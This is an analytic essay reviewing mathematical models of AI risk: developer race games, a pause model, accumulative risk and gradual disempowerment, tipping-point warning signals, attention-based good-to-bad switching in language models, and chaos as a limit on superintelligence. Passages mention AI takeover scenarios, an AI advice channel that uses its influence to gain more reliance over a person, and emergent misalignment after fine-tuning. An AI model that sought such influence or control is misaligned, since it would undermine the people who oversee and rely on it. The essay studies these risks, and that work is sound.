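*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who can work safely or cut corners. A safe developer needs W rounds to gain a decisive lead in some field of AI, and the winner receives a large prize, B. In each round the developers also share a smaller income, b, from the products they already have. Precautions cost each safe developer c per round. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and work s times as fast, but with probability p they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned.

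If the prize is large and close, b and c hardly matter. The average payoffs per round are then roughly these:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/(2W) | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)·sB/W | (1 − p)·sB/(2W) |

Suppose that B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p = 0.6. Two safe developers earn 50 each, and two unsafe ones earn 30 each. If one is unsafe and the other is safe, the unsafe one earns 60 and the safe one earns almost nothing. Each developer therefore earns more by being unsafe, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if both were safe than if both were unsafe.

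Strategies spread by imitation. A developer compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's payoff minus its own and β measures how strongly payoffs influence the choice. As in the replicator equation, strategies with higher payoffs become more common, but chance also affects which strategies spread.

Developers as a group earn more from safety when B/(2W) is larger than (1 − p)·sB/(2W), which simplifies to p > 1 − 1/s. Whether safety also spreads is a separate matter. Imitation favours it if it earns more than corner-cutting in an even mixture of the two, and adding up each row of the table turns this into p > 1 − 1/(3s). When s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

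- Above 0.78, setbacks are so likely that safety spreads without regulation.
- Between 0.33 and 0.78, unsafe development spreads although it makes the developers poorer, so Han and colleagues recommend regulation.
- Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and makes the developers richer, so enforced safety would lower their payoffs.

With more developers the middle zone grows, because a single unsafe developer can beat a whole group of safe ones.

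The advice changes if the prize is very distant. The income from each round then matters more than the prize. Monitoring does too, because an unsafe developer earns nothing in a round when it is caught cutting corners. Suppose b = 4, c = 1, p = 0.2 and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. Two unsafe developers earn 1.2 each and two safe ones earn 1. Safety still spreads, because a safe developer earns 1.8 against an unsafe rival, mostly from the rounds in which it has the whole market. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking here. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), punishing all unsafe behaviour can lower welfare in a short race too.

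These results follow from the equations, but "welfare" here means the developers' average payoff. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the racers share the damage from a setback, but the calculation leaves out people outside the race. The case for risk-taking in a short race also depends on how the model accounts for speed. Because payoffs are averaged per round, the same prize counts for 1.5 times as much if developers reach it in two-thirds of the time. If only the size of the prize counted, two safe developers would get B/2 each, two unsafe ones would get (1 − p)·B/2 each, and the zone in which cutting corners makes developers richer would almost disappear. An argument against regulation based on this model therefore depends on both ignoring harm to outsiders and valuing speed this way.

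Han and colleagues used a model because data on the AI race were lacking, so their numbers are illustrative. There is still little data. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most such models still assume that the winner takes all, and that there have been few attempts to quantify the effects of regulation.

### Do people race like this?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar race on 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player ahead at the end won 100 points. But the winner could lose everything, and the probability of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

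Both preregistered hypotheses failed. People made unsafe choices about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The first result fits poorly with the model. When imitation is strong, the model's most common strategy at 60 per cent leads to constant unsafe play once everyone uses it, while its most common strategy at 90 per cent leads to constant safe play.

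The model fits the data best when imitation is very weak, with β = 0.01. At that value, a player has a 52.5 per cent chance of copying a strategy that earns 10 points more, which is close to chance. The model's main mechanism, in which people copy higher-scoring strategies, therefore explains little of these players' behaviour.

Further analysis suggested that people instead reacted to each other, which is the idea behind Richardson's arms-race equations. When the race was level and a player had just made a safe choice, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these tests in advance, so the results need confirmation.

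Language models are not a convenient substitute for human players. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found no common strategy. Models with good recall of the rules sometimes failed to track the race or calculate expected payoffs. Presenting the same game in a different form could also change their choices.

### A model of pausing AI

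*Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, by WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, includes voters and politicians, whom the race models leave out. The team built the model with a free simulation tool at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.

The model has three layers. The first contains AI capabilities, safety research and the market. It feeds into a second layer of present harms and expected future ones, which cause public grievance. In the third layer, grievance leads to regulation, which slows the growth of capabilities and so closes a balancing loop. A reinforcing loop, in which better AI attracts investment and speeds up the next advance, works against it. Safety research also benefits from better AI, although more capable systems are harder to control. Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, and companies with an interest in growth obstruct it.

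Every quantity in the model ranges from 0 to 1. For capabilities, 1 means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can do. Many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that point. The model represents harm as a smooth "incident rate", although real grievance tends to jump after an event that makes headlines.

WillPetillo and colleagues looked for research to support each causal link, but they did not fit the model to data. They chose parameter values that express their own beliefs, and users can replace some of these with their own. When a run produced an implausible outcome, the group reconsidered the logic behind it. The runs therefore cannot test the group's beliefs, because the group used those same beliefs to decide which runs were acceptable. They describe the result of such modelling as "somewhat arbitrary", use the output mainly to check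 that the model is consistent, and have not yet tested how much changing the parameters affects it. They value the exercise because writing an assumption as a number exposes how vague it was.

Their clearest computed result comes from a much smaller model of capability and a limit on it. They describe it in words, but two equations reproduce the behaviour. Let C be capability and L the strength of the limit:

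dC/dt = a(C − L)

dL/dt = k(C − L)

Capability grows faster the further it is ahead of the limit, and regulators tighten the limit in response to the same gap. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the gap grows at the rate a − k. If k is larger than a, the gap closes and capability levels off, but if k is smaller, both the gap and capability grow exponentially. For example, if a is 0.5 per year, C starts at 1 and L starts at 0, capability levels off at 2 when k = 1 but passes 23 within ten years when k = 0.25.

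In this small model, whether growth stops depends only on the ratio of k to a, provided regulators react at once. But WillPetillo and colleagues stress that each step from harm to law takes time. If regulators respond to an out-of-date gap, k = 1 is enough to stop growth only when the delay is shorter than about 1.2 years. With a longer delay, capability and regulation overshoot each other in ever wider swings, as the room temperature did when the controller worked from an old reading.

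The group recommends shortening these delays, for example with transparency laws that let governments react sooner to an incident. This advice is sensible, but it comes from the diagram of causes and doesn't depend on the simulation. A forecast would need measured values of a and k, which nobody has.

### Harm that accumulates

The pause model stops at AGI. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, asks whether AI could destroy civilisation without any such milestone. Most writing on the subject concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, causes human extinction or permanent ruin. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

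Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, when AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake content has polluted public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and distrust hampers the effort to restore order. Governments facing unrest at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

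The scenario is coherent, but Kasirzadeh does not compute any of it and leaves dynamic models to future work. The graph that contrasts the two paths has no units on its time axis. The trigger is also a poor example of the argument's "modest perturbation", since a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. This is evidence that shocks travel further now, but not that societies would fail to recover. Help can also travel through these connections. In the simulations of power grids, closer links to communication networks usually made blackouts less severe.

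A simple equation shows what the argument needs. Let R be the strength of a society's institutions, from 0 to 1, and h the steady damage that AI does to them each year:

dR/dt = 0.4·R·(1 − R) − h

The first term represents repair, which is slow when institutions are weak because courts, schools and newspapers help to repair one another. If h is 0.075, institutions settle at a strength of 0.75 and collapse only if a shock pushes them below 0.25. If h rises to 0.096, they settle at 0.6 and the threshold for collapse rises to 0.4. The society still looks fairly healthy, but a shock of just over 0.2 now makes its institutions collapse, compared with just over 0.5 before. If h exceeds 0.1, they collapse without any shock.

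This is a simple version of Kasirzadeh's mechanism, and it depends entirely on the repair term. If repair is 0.4·(1 − R), so that people rebuild fastest when the damage is worst, institutions settle at 0.76 when h is 0.096 and recover from any single shock. Both repair rules are plausible, but only the first allows irreversible collapse.

*Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026) simulates how public trust and controversy over AI influence each other. A controversy disturbs trust, but the system loses its ability to recover only if its parameters change. The paper states that the model represents recovery under fixed conditions, not irreversible tipping, so it is not evidence for or against Kasirzadeh's trigger.

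In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) looks at similar processes as "structural risks", which arise from the way AI interacts with incentives, institutions and the balance of power. Kilian sorts them into three groups. In the first, social pressures make AI dangerous, as when competition leads a company to release an untested model. In the second, AI changes society, as social media algorithms may have changed politics. In the third, the two effects reinforce each other, as when distrust between armed states leads each to automate its weapons further, which deepens the distrust.

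The scheme helps find causes that an investigation of a single accident would miss. But Kilian concedes that assigning a risk to a group is partly a chicken-and-egg problem, and proposes simulation as later research. The scheme has no rates for its loops, so it can't be used to tell which ones keep growing and which die out.

### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of human control that requires no collapse. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises the argument, AI systems increasingly outcompete people in employment and culture. Once the economy and other institutions depend less on people, people are less able to keep those institutions in line with human values. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a feedback loop within this argument, in which a culture shaped by AI distorts politics, bad politics produces bad regulation,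 and bad regulation speeds up AI adoption, which changes culture further.

*Who's in Charge?* adds an earlier stage, in which people may compete with others who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If people with assistants are more productive, competition will favour them even if their work reflects human values less well.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues use only reinforcing feedback, so their societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička argues that real people would notice what was happening, disagree about it and organise, and expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives.

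The objection identifies a real gap, but it is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose graph includes partial recoveries and who asks when balancing feedback could no longer contain the damage. The objection also doesn't show that resistance would succeed. The small model of capability and regulation has a balancing loop from the start, yet capability still runs away if k is smaller than a. Jedlička gives good reasons to think that k is above zero but no way to estimate it.

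The loop is easier to formalise for one person. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a person follows an AI's advice with some probability and otherwise acts as they would have without it. Reliance grows with use and fades with disuse, so an AI can use its current influence to gain more. The paper calls its equation a caricature, chosen because it allows proofs. The equation leaves out people who use the advice to form a plan of their own, and it does not extend to a society in which people warn one another or change the law.

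### A shock from inside the system

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) calls AGI an "endogenous" shock, meaning one that a system generates itself. The paper argues that societies have always pursued incompatible goals, such as economic growth and a stable environment, and survived because decisions were slow and most damage stayed local, which left time to correct mistakes. AGI would speed up decisions and connect parts of society more tightly, so conflicts between these goals would become crises faster than institutions could adapt.

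The paper has no equations or simulations of AI and society. It cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's preferences can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, but that theorem does not involve time, so it cannot show that faster decisions lead to collapse. The evidence consists of past cases, including the 2010 flash crash, the financial crisis of 2007–08 and a false alarm of nuclear attack in the Soviet Union in 1983. These cases show that fast, tightly connected systems can become dangerous, but not how often they do, because Sornette and colleagues picked cases in which something went wrong.

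The paper gives one date for a major transition, about 2050, give or take 20 years. The date comes from earlier studies of long-run growth, including a 2001 paper on finite-time singularities in world population and the economy, so it isn't evidence about AI in particular. Such curves also have a poor record. The 1960 population curve failed because birth rates fell, and Sornette and colleagues write that population growth stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century.

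Their argument also depends on AI speeding up damage more than repair. In the equation for institutions, doubling both the damage h and the repair rate of 0.4 makes events happen twice as fast but leaves every threshold unchanged. Institutions may well adapt more slowly than AI spreads, but this needs to be measured.

Sornette and colleagues recommend preserving useful delays, such as multi-step approval before an AI makes an irreversible decision. This is consistent with the advice to shorten delays in regulation, because slowing a reinforcing loop and speeding up the balancing loop that should contain it both make a runaway less likely.

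### Do small early choices decide the future?

In *Two Opposing Views on AGI Safety*, the AI researcher Joshua Achiam suggests that many disputes about AI risk stem from two views of history. In the first, which Achiam compares to chaos theory, small choices made during a short period now determine the whole future. In the second, history resembles statistical mechanics, where the individual movements of huge numbers of particles average out. On this view, many AI systems appear gradually, and single events make little difference in the long run. Achiam gives about 10 per cent weight to the first view and 90 per cent to the second.

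The first view, in which a short decisive period is followed by a settled course, is more like a system near the edge of a basin of attraction than a chaotic one. In a chaotic system, small differences matter all the time, so later accidents would scramble the effects of today's choices.

In the race model, the outcome may or may not depend on how many developers start out safe. With the payoffs in the table and s = 1.5, a setback risk of 0.5 makes unsafe development the better choice against any rival, so it takes over whatever the starting mix. At a risk of 0.7, a developer facing a safe rival earns 50 by being safe and 45 by being unsafe, so each strategy gives the higher payoff once it is common enough. If chance plays no part, safety takes over when more than about 82 per cent of developers start out safe, and unsafe development takes over when fewer do. At that risk, a few developers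 could decide the outcome, but nobody can measure the risk of a setback accurately enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.7.

Han and colleagues' own calculation cannot show this dependence on initial conditions. They compute how often each strategy appears in the very long run, after random copying and experimenting have erased the effect of those conditions, so their method assumes the second view. Similarly, the choice of repair rule in the equation for institutions determines which view the result supports. None of these models can therefore be used to decide between Achiam's two views, because each model's answer depends on an assumption or a parameter that nobody has measured.

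Comparing real cases could help answer narrower questions. If several countries adopt different early rules for the same AI product, researchers can check years later whether its use and harms have become similar across those countries or still differ widely. That would show whether the effects of early choices last in one industry, but researchers can't make the same comparison for civilisation as a whole because it has only one history.

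## Can a tipping point be seen coming?

Some systems change their behaviour in a recognisable way as they approach a tipping point. If AI systems, or societies that use them, did the same, people could get a warning without knowing the exact equations governing them. The idea comes from the mathematics of the fold bifurcation.

### How a stable state disappears

The simplest equation with a fold has one state, x, and one parameter, a:

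dx/dt = a − x²

If a = 1, the rate of change is zero at x = 1 and x = −1. The fixed point at 1 is stable, because the state falls towards it from 1.1 and rises towards it from 0.9. The fixed point at −1 is unstable, and it marks the edge of the basin of attraction of 1, because the state rises to 1 from −0.9 but falls without limit from −1.1.

In general the stable state is √a and the unstable one is −√a. As a falls to 0, the two move together and merge. When a is negative, neither state exists, and x falls from any starting point because its rate of change is negative everywhere. Raising a above 0 again does not bring back a system that has already fallen below −√a.

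Let u be a small deviation from the stable state. Substituting x = √a + u into the equation gives du/dt = −2√a·u − u². The u² term is negligible when u is small, so the deviation shrinks at the rate 2√a. This rate goes to zero as the system approaches the fold, so disturbances take longer and longer to fade.

Real systems constantly receive small random nudges. When each nudge fades slowly, later ones add to it, so the state varies more widely and resembles its own recent past more closely. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives formulas for both effects. If the nudges have strength σ, the variance is σ²/(4√a), and the correlation between values one unit of time apart is e^(−2√a).

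| a | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to halve | Variance compared with a = 1 | Correlation one time unit apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.69 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 10 | 0.82 |

This is critical slowing down. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) proposed it as a general warning sign because it occurs near every fold, whether in a lake, a climate or a market. To detect it, the paper suggested either disturbing the system slightly and timing its recovery, or watching its natural fluctuations for rising variance and correlation.

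Slowing down does not show how bad the coming change will be. Scheffer and colleagues note that systems also slow down before thresholds that are not catastrophic. In the logistic map, a small deviation takes about 3 steps to halve at r = 2.8 and about 34 steps at r = 2.98, yet at r = 3 the population only begins a gentle two-year cycle.

### Tipping without a warning

A random nudge can push a system out of its basin while the parameter stays the same. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, simulated a system with two stable states to compare this case with a true approach to a fold. Variance and correlation both rose before the jump when they moved the parameter slowly towards the fold, but neither rose when they held the parameter fixed and waited for stronger noise to cause a jump.

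Ditlevsen and Johnsen then examined the abrupt warmings during the last ice age that are recorded in a Greenland ice core. None of these jumps followed a significant rise in both variance and correlation, so they concluded that noise had caused the jumps and that detecting such jumps early "might be wishful thinking". A later analysis, *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015), supports their conclusion in part, finding that noise partly caused the warmings.

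Ditlevsen and Johnsen also insist that both signs must appear together. Near a fold, variance and correlation both rise because the system recovers more slowly from nudges. If the nudges themselves get stronger, variance rises alone and the recovery rate does not change. The system may still tip, but from a larger shock and not because its stable state is disappearing.

Historical records can also make the method look better than it is. Suppose a thousand identical lakes have a constant parameter, and ten of them tip by chance. Each of the ten must first have wandered towards the edge of its basin of attraction, where the pull back to equilibrium is weak, and this wandering can look like critical slowing down. Many of the other lakes wandered too, but a researcher who studies only collapses never sees them. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*,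 simulated systems that had tipped by chance and found that the common warning statistics gave more false positives. They found that fitting a model of the system to the data reduces the bias, and noted that experiments with replicates avoid it.

A warning can arrive too late because people may be measuring the wrong thing. Suppose the measured quantity includes unrelated noise with ten times the variance that the critical part has at a = 1, and an alarm sounds when total variance rises 50 per cent above its starting level. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formulas, the alarm would sound at a = 0.44 without the unrelated noise, but only at a = 0.024 with it. Some systems collapse without showing the usual signals at all, as Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013) found in fairly simple ecological models in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*. They argue that knowing whether a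 warning will come requires detailed knowledge of the bifurcation, which people often obtain only after the collapse.

Early warning signals can also be false alarms. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the signals but never tip.

### How the signals have performed

The best evidence comes from controlled experiments. Scheffer and colleagues cite experiments with lasers and neurons that confirmed critical slowing down at bifurcations. The evidence is weaker outside such settings. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data, even though lakes are a standard example of systems with tipping points.

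*Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment* (2025) compared collapsing populations with controls, which protects it from the prosecutor's fallacy. The variability of population size, one of three statistical indicators the researchers tried, rose about one generation before the collapse. Changes in the animals' behaviour appeared about twice as early, and changes in their bodies also came before the rise in variability. Someone who knew the signs of stress in these animals would have had more time to act than someone who watched only the statistical indicators.

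*Lack of Critical Slowing Down* (2016) found no slowing before financial market crashes, but prices had become more variable before every known crash in the data. Variability also rose strongly on seven other occasions without a crash following. An investor could use rising variability as a warning, but it does not show that a fold is near or when a crash will happen.

### Perrier's link between thresholds and huge losses

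Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, applies the fold to AI. A parameter α, such as the computing power used in training or the strength of attacks on a system, varies at random. If α rises above a critical value, α_c, the AI jumps from a safe state to a dangerous one and causes a loss, Y. The model draws on catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics whose applications were already controversial in the 1970s.

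Perrier's theorem makes two claims about very large losses, but the algebra does not support both at once. The first is that the probability of such a loss is essentially the probability that α crosses the threshold. The second is that losses have a power-law tail, meaning the probability of a loss above y falls only in proportion to y^(−k) for some fixed k. If k = 1, a loss ten times as large is only ten times as rare, so a few extreme events account for most of the expected damage.

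The example does not fit the theorem's assumptions. Perrier uses the potential V = x³ − αx, and the state x changes at the rate −dV/dx. This gives dx/dt = α − 3x², which is the fold equation with a different scale. Its equilibria are ±√(α/3), so a stable state exists only when α is above the threshold of 0, whereas the theorem needs a safe state below it. Reversing the sign of α would correct this, but then there would be no dangerous state to jump to. Beyond the threshold, x would keep decreasing, and the size of the loss would depend on whatever finally stopped it, which the equation leaves out.

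The theorem and its proof also contradict each other. The theorem replaces the event "the loss is above y" with the event "α is above α_c by at least η(y)", and requires the offset η(y) to shrink to zero as y grows. But the proof derives η(y) = C·y^(1/(mp)), which grows without limit. Here m describes how the state depends on the distance past the threshold, and p describes how the loss depends on the state.

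In the proof, the dangerous state can be proportional to either (α − α_c)^m or (α − α_c)^(−m), and the two give very different results. To compare them, let d = α − α_c follow a standard normal distribution, so that α crosses the threshold half the time, and let mp = 1.

| Loss after crossing | Chance of a loss above 1 | Above 10 | Above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = d (growing offset) | 16% | less than 10⁻²² | practically zero |
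| Y = 1/d (shrinking offset) | 34% | 4.0% | 0.40% |

With Y = d, the loss has a power-law tail only if α already had one. With Y = 1/d, the loss has a power-law tail even if α follows an ordinary bell curve, because a loss above y requires d to fall between 0 and 1/y, and the probability of falling in such a narrow interval is proportional to its width. For other values of m and p, the exponent k is 1/(mp).

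But the theorem also fails for this version. The largest losses come from barely crossing the threshold, so for a loss above y, α must exceed α_c by less than η(y), not by more. If the theorem's inequality held with a shrinking offset, the chance of a loss above y would approach 50 per cent as y grew, which would mean an infinite loss half the time. The 1/d version is also hard to interpret, because pushing an AI further past the danger point would reduce the damage.

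A more realistic fold leads to a distant but finite state. The loss is then about equally large however far α passes the threshold, so the chance of a large loss is the chance of crossing. Perrier's first claim then holds, but the result is not a power law. The practical advice is to find the critical parameter and keep it well away from the threshold. This does not depend on the theorem, but it does require identifying the parameter, and Perrier acknowledges that what α stands for is an open question.

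### When an answer turns bad

In *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, physicists at George Washington University, derived a formula for the moment when a language model's output switches from good to bad. Researchers can calculate the proposed threshold from the model's own activations.

They reduce the model to a single attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when the model generates the next one. The vectors P, G and B represent the prompt, a good word and a bad word. The dot product of two vectors, such as P·G, grows with their lengths and with how closely their directions match. At each step the head averages the vectors of the text so far, giving more weight to those that match the latest word, and outputs the word whose vector has the largest dot product with this average.

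After n good words, the prompt has a weight proportional to e^(P·G), and the good words together have a weight proportional to n·e^(G·G). The bad word overtakes the good one when

e^(P·G)·P·(B − G) + n·e^(G·G)·G·(B − G) > 0

The first term is negative if the prompt favours the good word. The second is positive if G·B is larger than G·G, and it grows with every good word. The switch comes when the two cancel:

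n* = e^(P·G − G·G) × [P·(G − B)] / [G·(B − G)]

If P·G = 1, P·B = 0.65, G·G = 1 and G·B = 1.1, then n* = 0.35/0.1 = 3.5, so the head produces four good words and then a bad one. Johnson and Huo describe this as attention spreading thinner over a growing number of good words until it snaps. They also infer that saying "please" makes almost no difference, since polite words should have small dot products with both G and B.

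The formula is exact for this head, but the head is much simpler than a real model. It ignores word order, and its query and key matrices leave the vectors unchanged, when normally they would transform them before the comparison. The condition G·B > G·G is also demanding. It can hold only if the bad word's vector is longer than the good word's, so there would never be a delayed switch if all vectors had the same length. The only check in 2025 was a numerical run of the same head, which had to agree because the formula is exact for that head.

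Johnson and Huo (2026) later tested the formula on real models in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*. They used six models with 124 to 410 million parameters and three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. For each question, they averaged the activations for six good and six bad phrases to get the two vectors. After the model wrote one token, they used the formula to predict whether bad content would come at once or after a delay. The prediction was right in 16 of 18 cases.

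That is less impressive than it sounds, because always predicting that bad content would come at once would have been right 13 times. If the cases were independent, a guesser with that success rate would get 16 or more right about 9 per cent of the time. The prediction and the main measure of when the output turned bad also both came from the model's activations, so they were not independent. A separate check of the sentences' meaning agreed with that measure in 16 cases, and both disagreements involved negations such as "The Earth is not flat".

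In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) added a model with 12 billion parameters, which brought the total to 19 correct predictions out of 21. They compared this with a 50 per cent success rate, which is too low a baseline given the imbalance. None of the seven models had the safety training of a modern chatbot.

The same paper uses 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The more bad content a conversation already contained, the more likely the next reply was to be bad, while conversation length made no clear difference. The formula predicts this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that some conversations are about more dangerous subjects than others. Bad replies also clustered in time within conversations, which a change of subject would explain, though a fixed subject would not.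 The test used message labels and did not measure any vectors.

The derivation in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) covers any number of layers. Extra layers keep more of the prompt's influence, so in the simplified model the switch comes later. Huo and Johnson do not claim to describe every way a model can fail.

At this kind of tipping point, the scores of two possible outputs cross as the text grows, much like the near-ties that send two runs of a language model in different directions. This differs from a fold, in which a stable state slows down and disappears as a parameter changes. The natural warning sign is therefore the gap between the scores rather than variance. A monitor that tracks this gap would be useful if the gap shrank steadily before bad answers in modern chatbots and stayed wide before good ones, and if the monitor gave fewer false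 alarms than a program that only reads the text.

### Sudden changes in training

Models can also change abruptly while they learn. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small networks on arithmetic problems and discovered an effect they called grokking. One network answered its training problems almost perfectly within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do equally well on problems it had not seen. For most of that time, its score on new problems showed little sign of the coming improvement.

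Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that the change was less sudden inside the network. They found that a small network used trigonometric identities to add numbers, then measured how much of this method was present at each step of training. It grew gradually, well before the score on new problems jumped. A suitable internal measure can therefore give a warning, but the researchers could build theirs only after they had understood the finished method. It would not reveal an unknown ability in a large model.

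A related dispute is whether language models gain abilities abruptly as they get larger. Jason Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities were absent in small models and appeared in larger ones, and that nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small models. The next year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many such jumps are artefacts of how researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises smoothly from 50 to 80 and then to 95 per cent, its score jumps from 0.1 to 11 and then to 60 per cent.

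This explains many of the reported cases, but it doesn't make the jumps harmless. A program that must run without an error, or a cyberattack that needs ten steps in a row, works only if every step is right. It also doesn't explain every case. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that performance on some tasks stayed at the level of guessing until a model's general prediction error fell below a certain value, even when they used smoother scores.

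Work from 2025 by Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggests another explanation. They trained copies of the same model that differed only in their random seed, and on some tasks one group of copies learned the skill while the rest did not. The share of successful copies rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one copy of each size could see a sudden jump. This resembles a system with two basins of attraction, in which chance decides where each copy ends up. Training many small copies could also help forecast the skills of larger models, since a few copies may learn a skill that most models of their size lack, but doing the same with large models is too expensive.

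Developers can also deliberately make an ability appear earlier. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on a task makes the jump appear in less capable models. In some cases they could use this to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability. This works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

For safety, the most relevant case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task causes bad behaviour in other areas too. In 2025, Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch found that the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the training loss changes with the model's weights, peaked before the model's behaviour changed. A developer who saw the peak could pause and test the model. But the peak shows only that something is changing quickly, and a model learning a useful skill might produce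 one too.

### What a warning system would have to measure

A warning based on critical slowing down needs a quantity that weakens before the failure and a parameter that moves slowly towards the threshold. For the second condition, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen require the random nudges to be much faster than the system's recovery, and the recovery to be much faster than the change in the parameter.

AI development often violates this condition because a new model replaces the old one in a single step. If a company's release moves a from 1 to −0.1, no measurements exist for the values in between, however carefully people watched the old model. Training fits the condition better because the network changes in many small steps, and developers can save and test it as often as they like.

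The amount of data needed depends on the recovery time, which is 1 divided by the recovery rate. A record covering 50 recovery times gives the variance with an error of about 20 per cent, which is accurate enough to detect a doubling. Testers should take several readings per recovery time, because readings further apart have little correlation whatever the state of the system. If a group of AI agents takes a day to return to normal after a disturbance, testers need several readings a day for about seven weeks. That is feasible, but it takes up much of the time before the next model arrives.

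For whole societies, the wait is too long to be useful. In the earlier equation for institutions that AI gradually damages, the recovery time is 5 years when the damage h is 0.075, so 50 recovery times take 250 years. Damage could reach the threshold at h = 0.1 long before a warning could be detected in the statistics.

Active tests need much less time. Researchers can copy a group of agents a thousand times, disturb each copy once and measure how quickly it recovers. They can change one parameter, such as the number of agents, their memory length or their reaction speed, and repeat the test. Kaplanski's experiments with text inserted into a model's loop come close to this design. If recovery slowed steadily before the group began to oscillate or run away, developers could run the same test before each release. Testing groups that never failed as well would guard against the prosecutor's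 fallacy.

If few systems are near a tipping point, even a fairly good test would give mostly false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are close to one, and a test detects 80 per cent of these but also falsely flags 10 per cent of the rest. It would give 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. A developer could reasonably respond to such an alarm with further tests or a slower release, but it would be weak grounds for announcing that a disaster was near.

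## Does chaos limit what a superintelligent AI could do?

Forecasts of a chaotic system fail because tiny measurement errors grow, and greater intelligence does not remove those errors. Chaos might therefore also limit a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at almost every intellectual task. Stories of AI takeover sometimes assume that it could foresee the effects of its actions in great detail. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, argues that some of these predictions are impossible for any intelligence.

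### Twelve bounces

The group's main example is pinball. Imagine three round bumpers with a radius R of 2 cm and gaps L of 5 cm between them, and a ball that bounces among them without friction. Suppose that the ball's path is a small distance d to one side of where someone thinks it is. Because the bumper is round, the ball meets its surface at an angle that differs by at least d/R from the expected one. A bounce doubles this difference, so the ball's new direction is off by at least 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap, its position is off by at least

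L × 2d/R = 5d

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. If the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, 12 bounces enlarge it to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because measuring the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain.

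As in the logistic map, better instruments help little. Someone who located the ball only to within 0.1 mm, a million times less precisely, could still predict about three bounces ahead.

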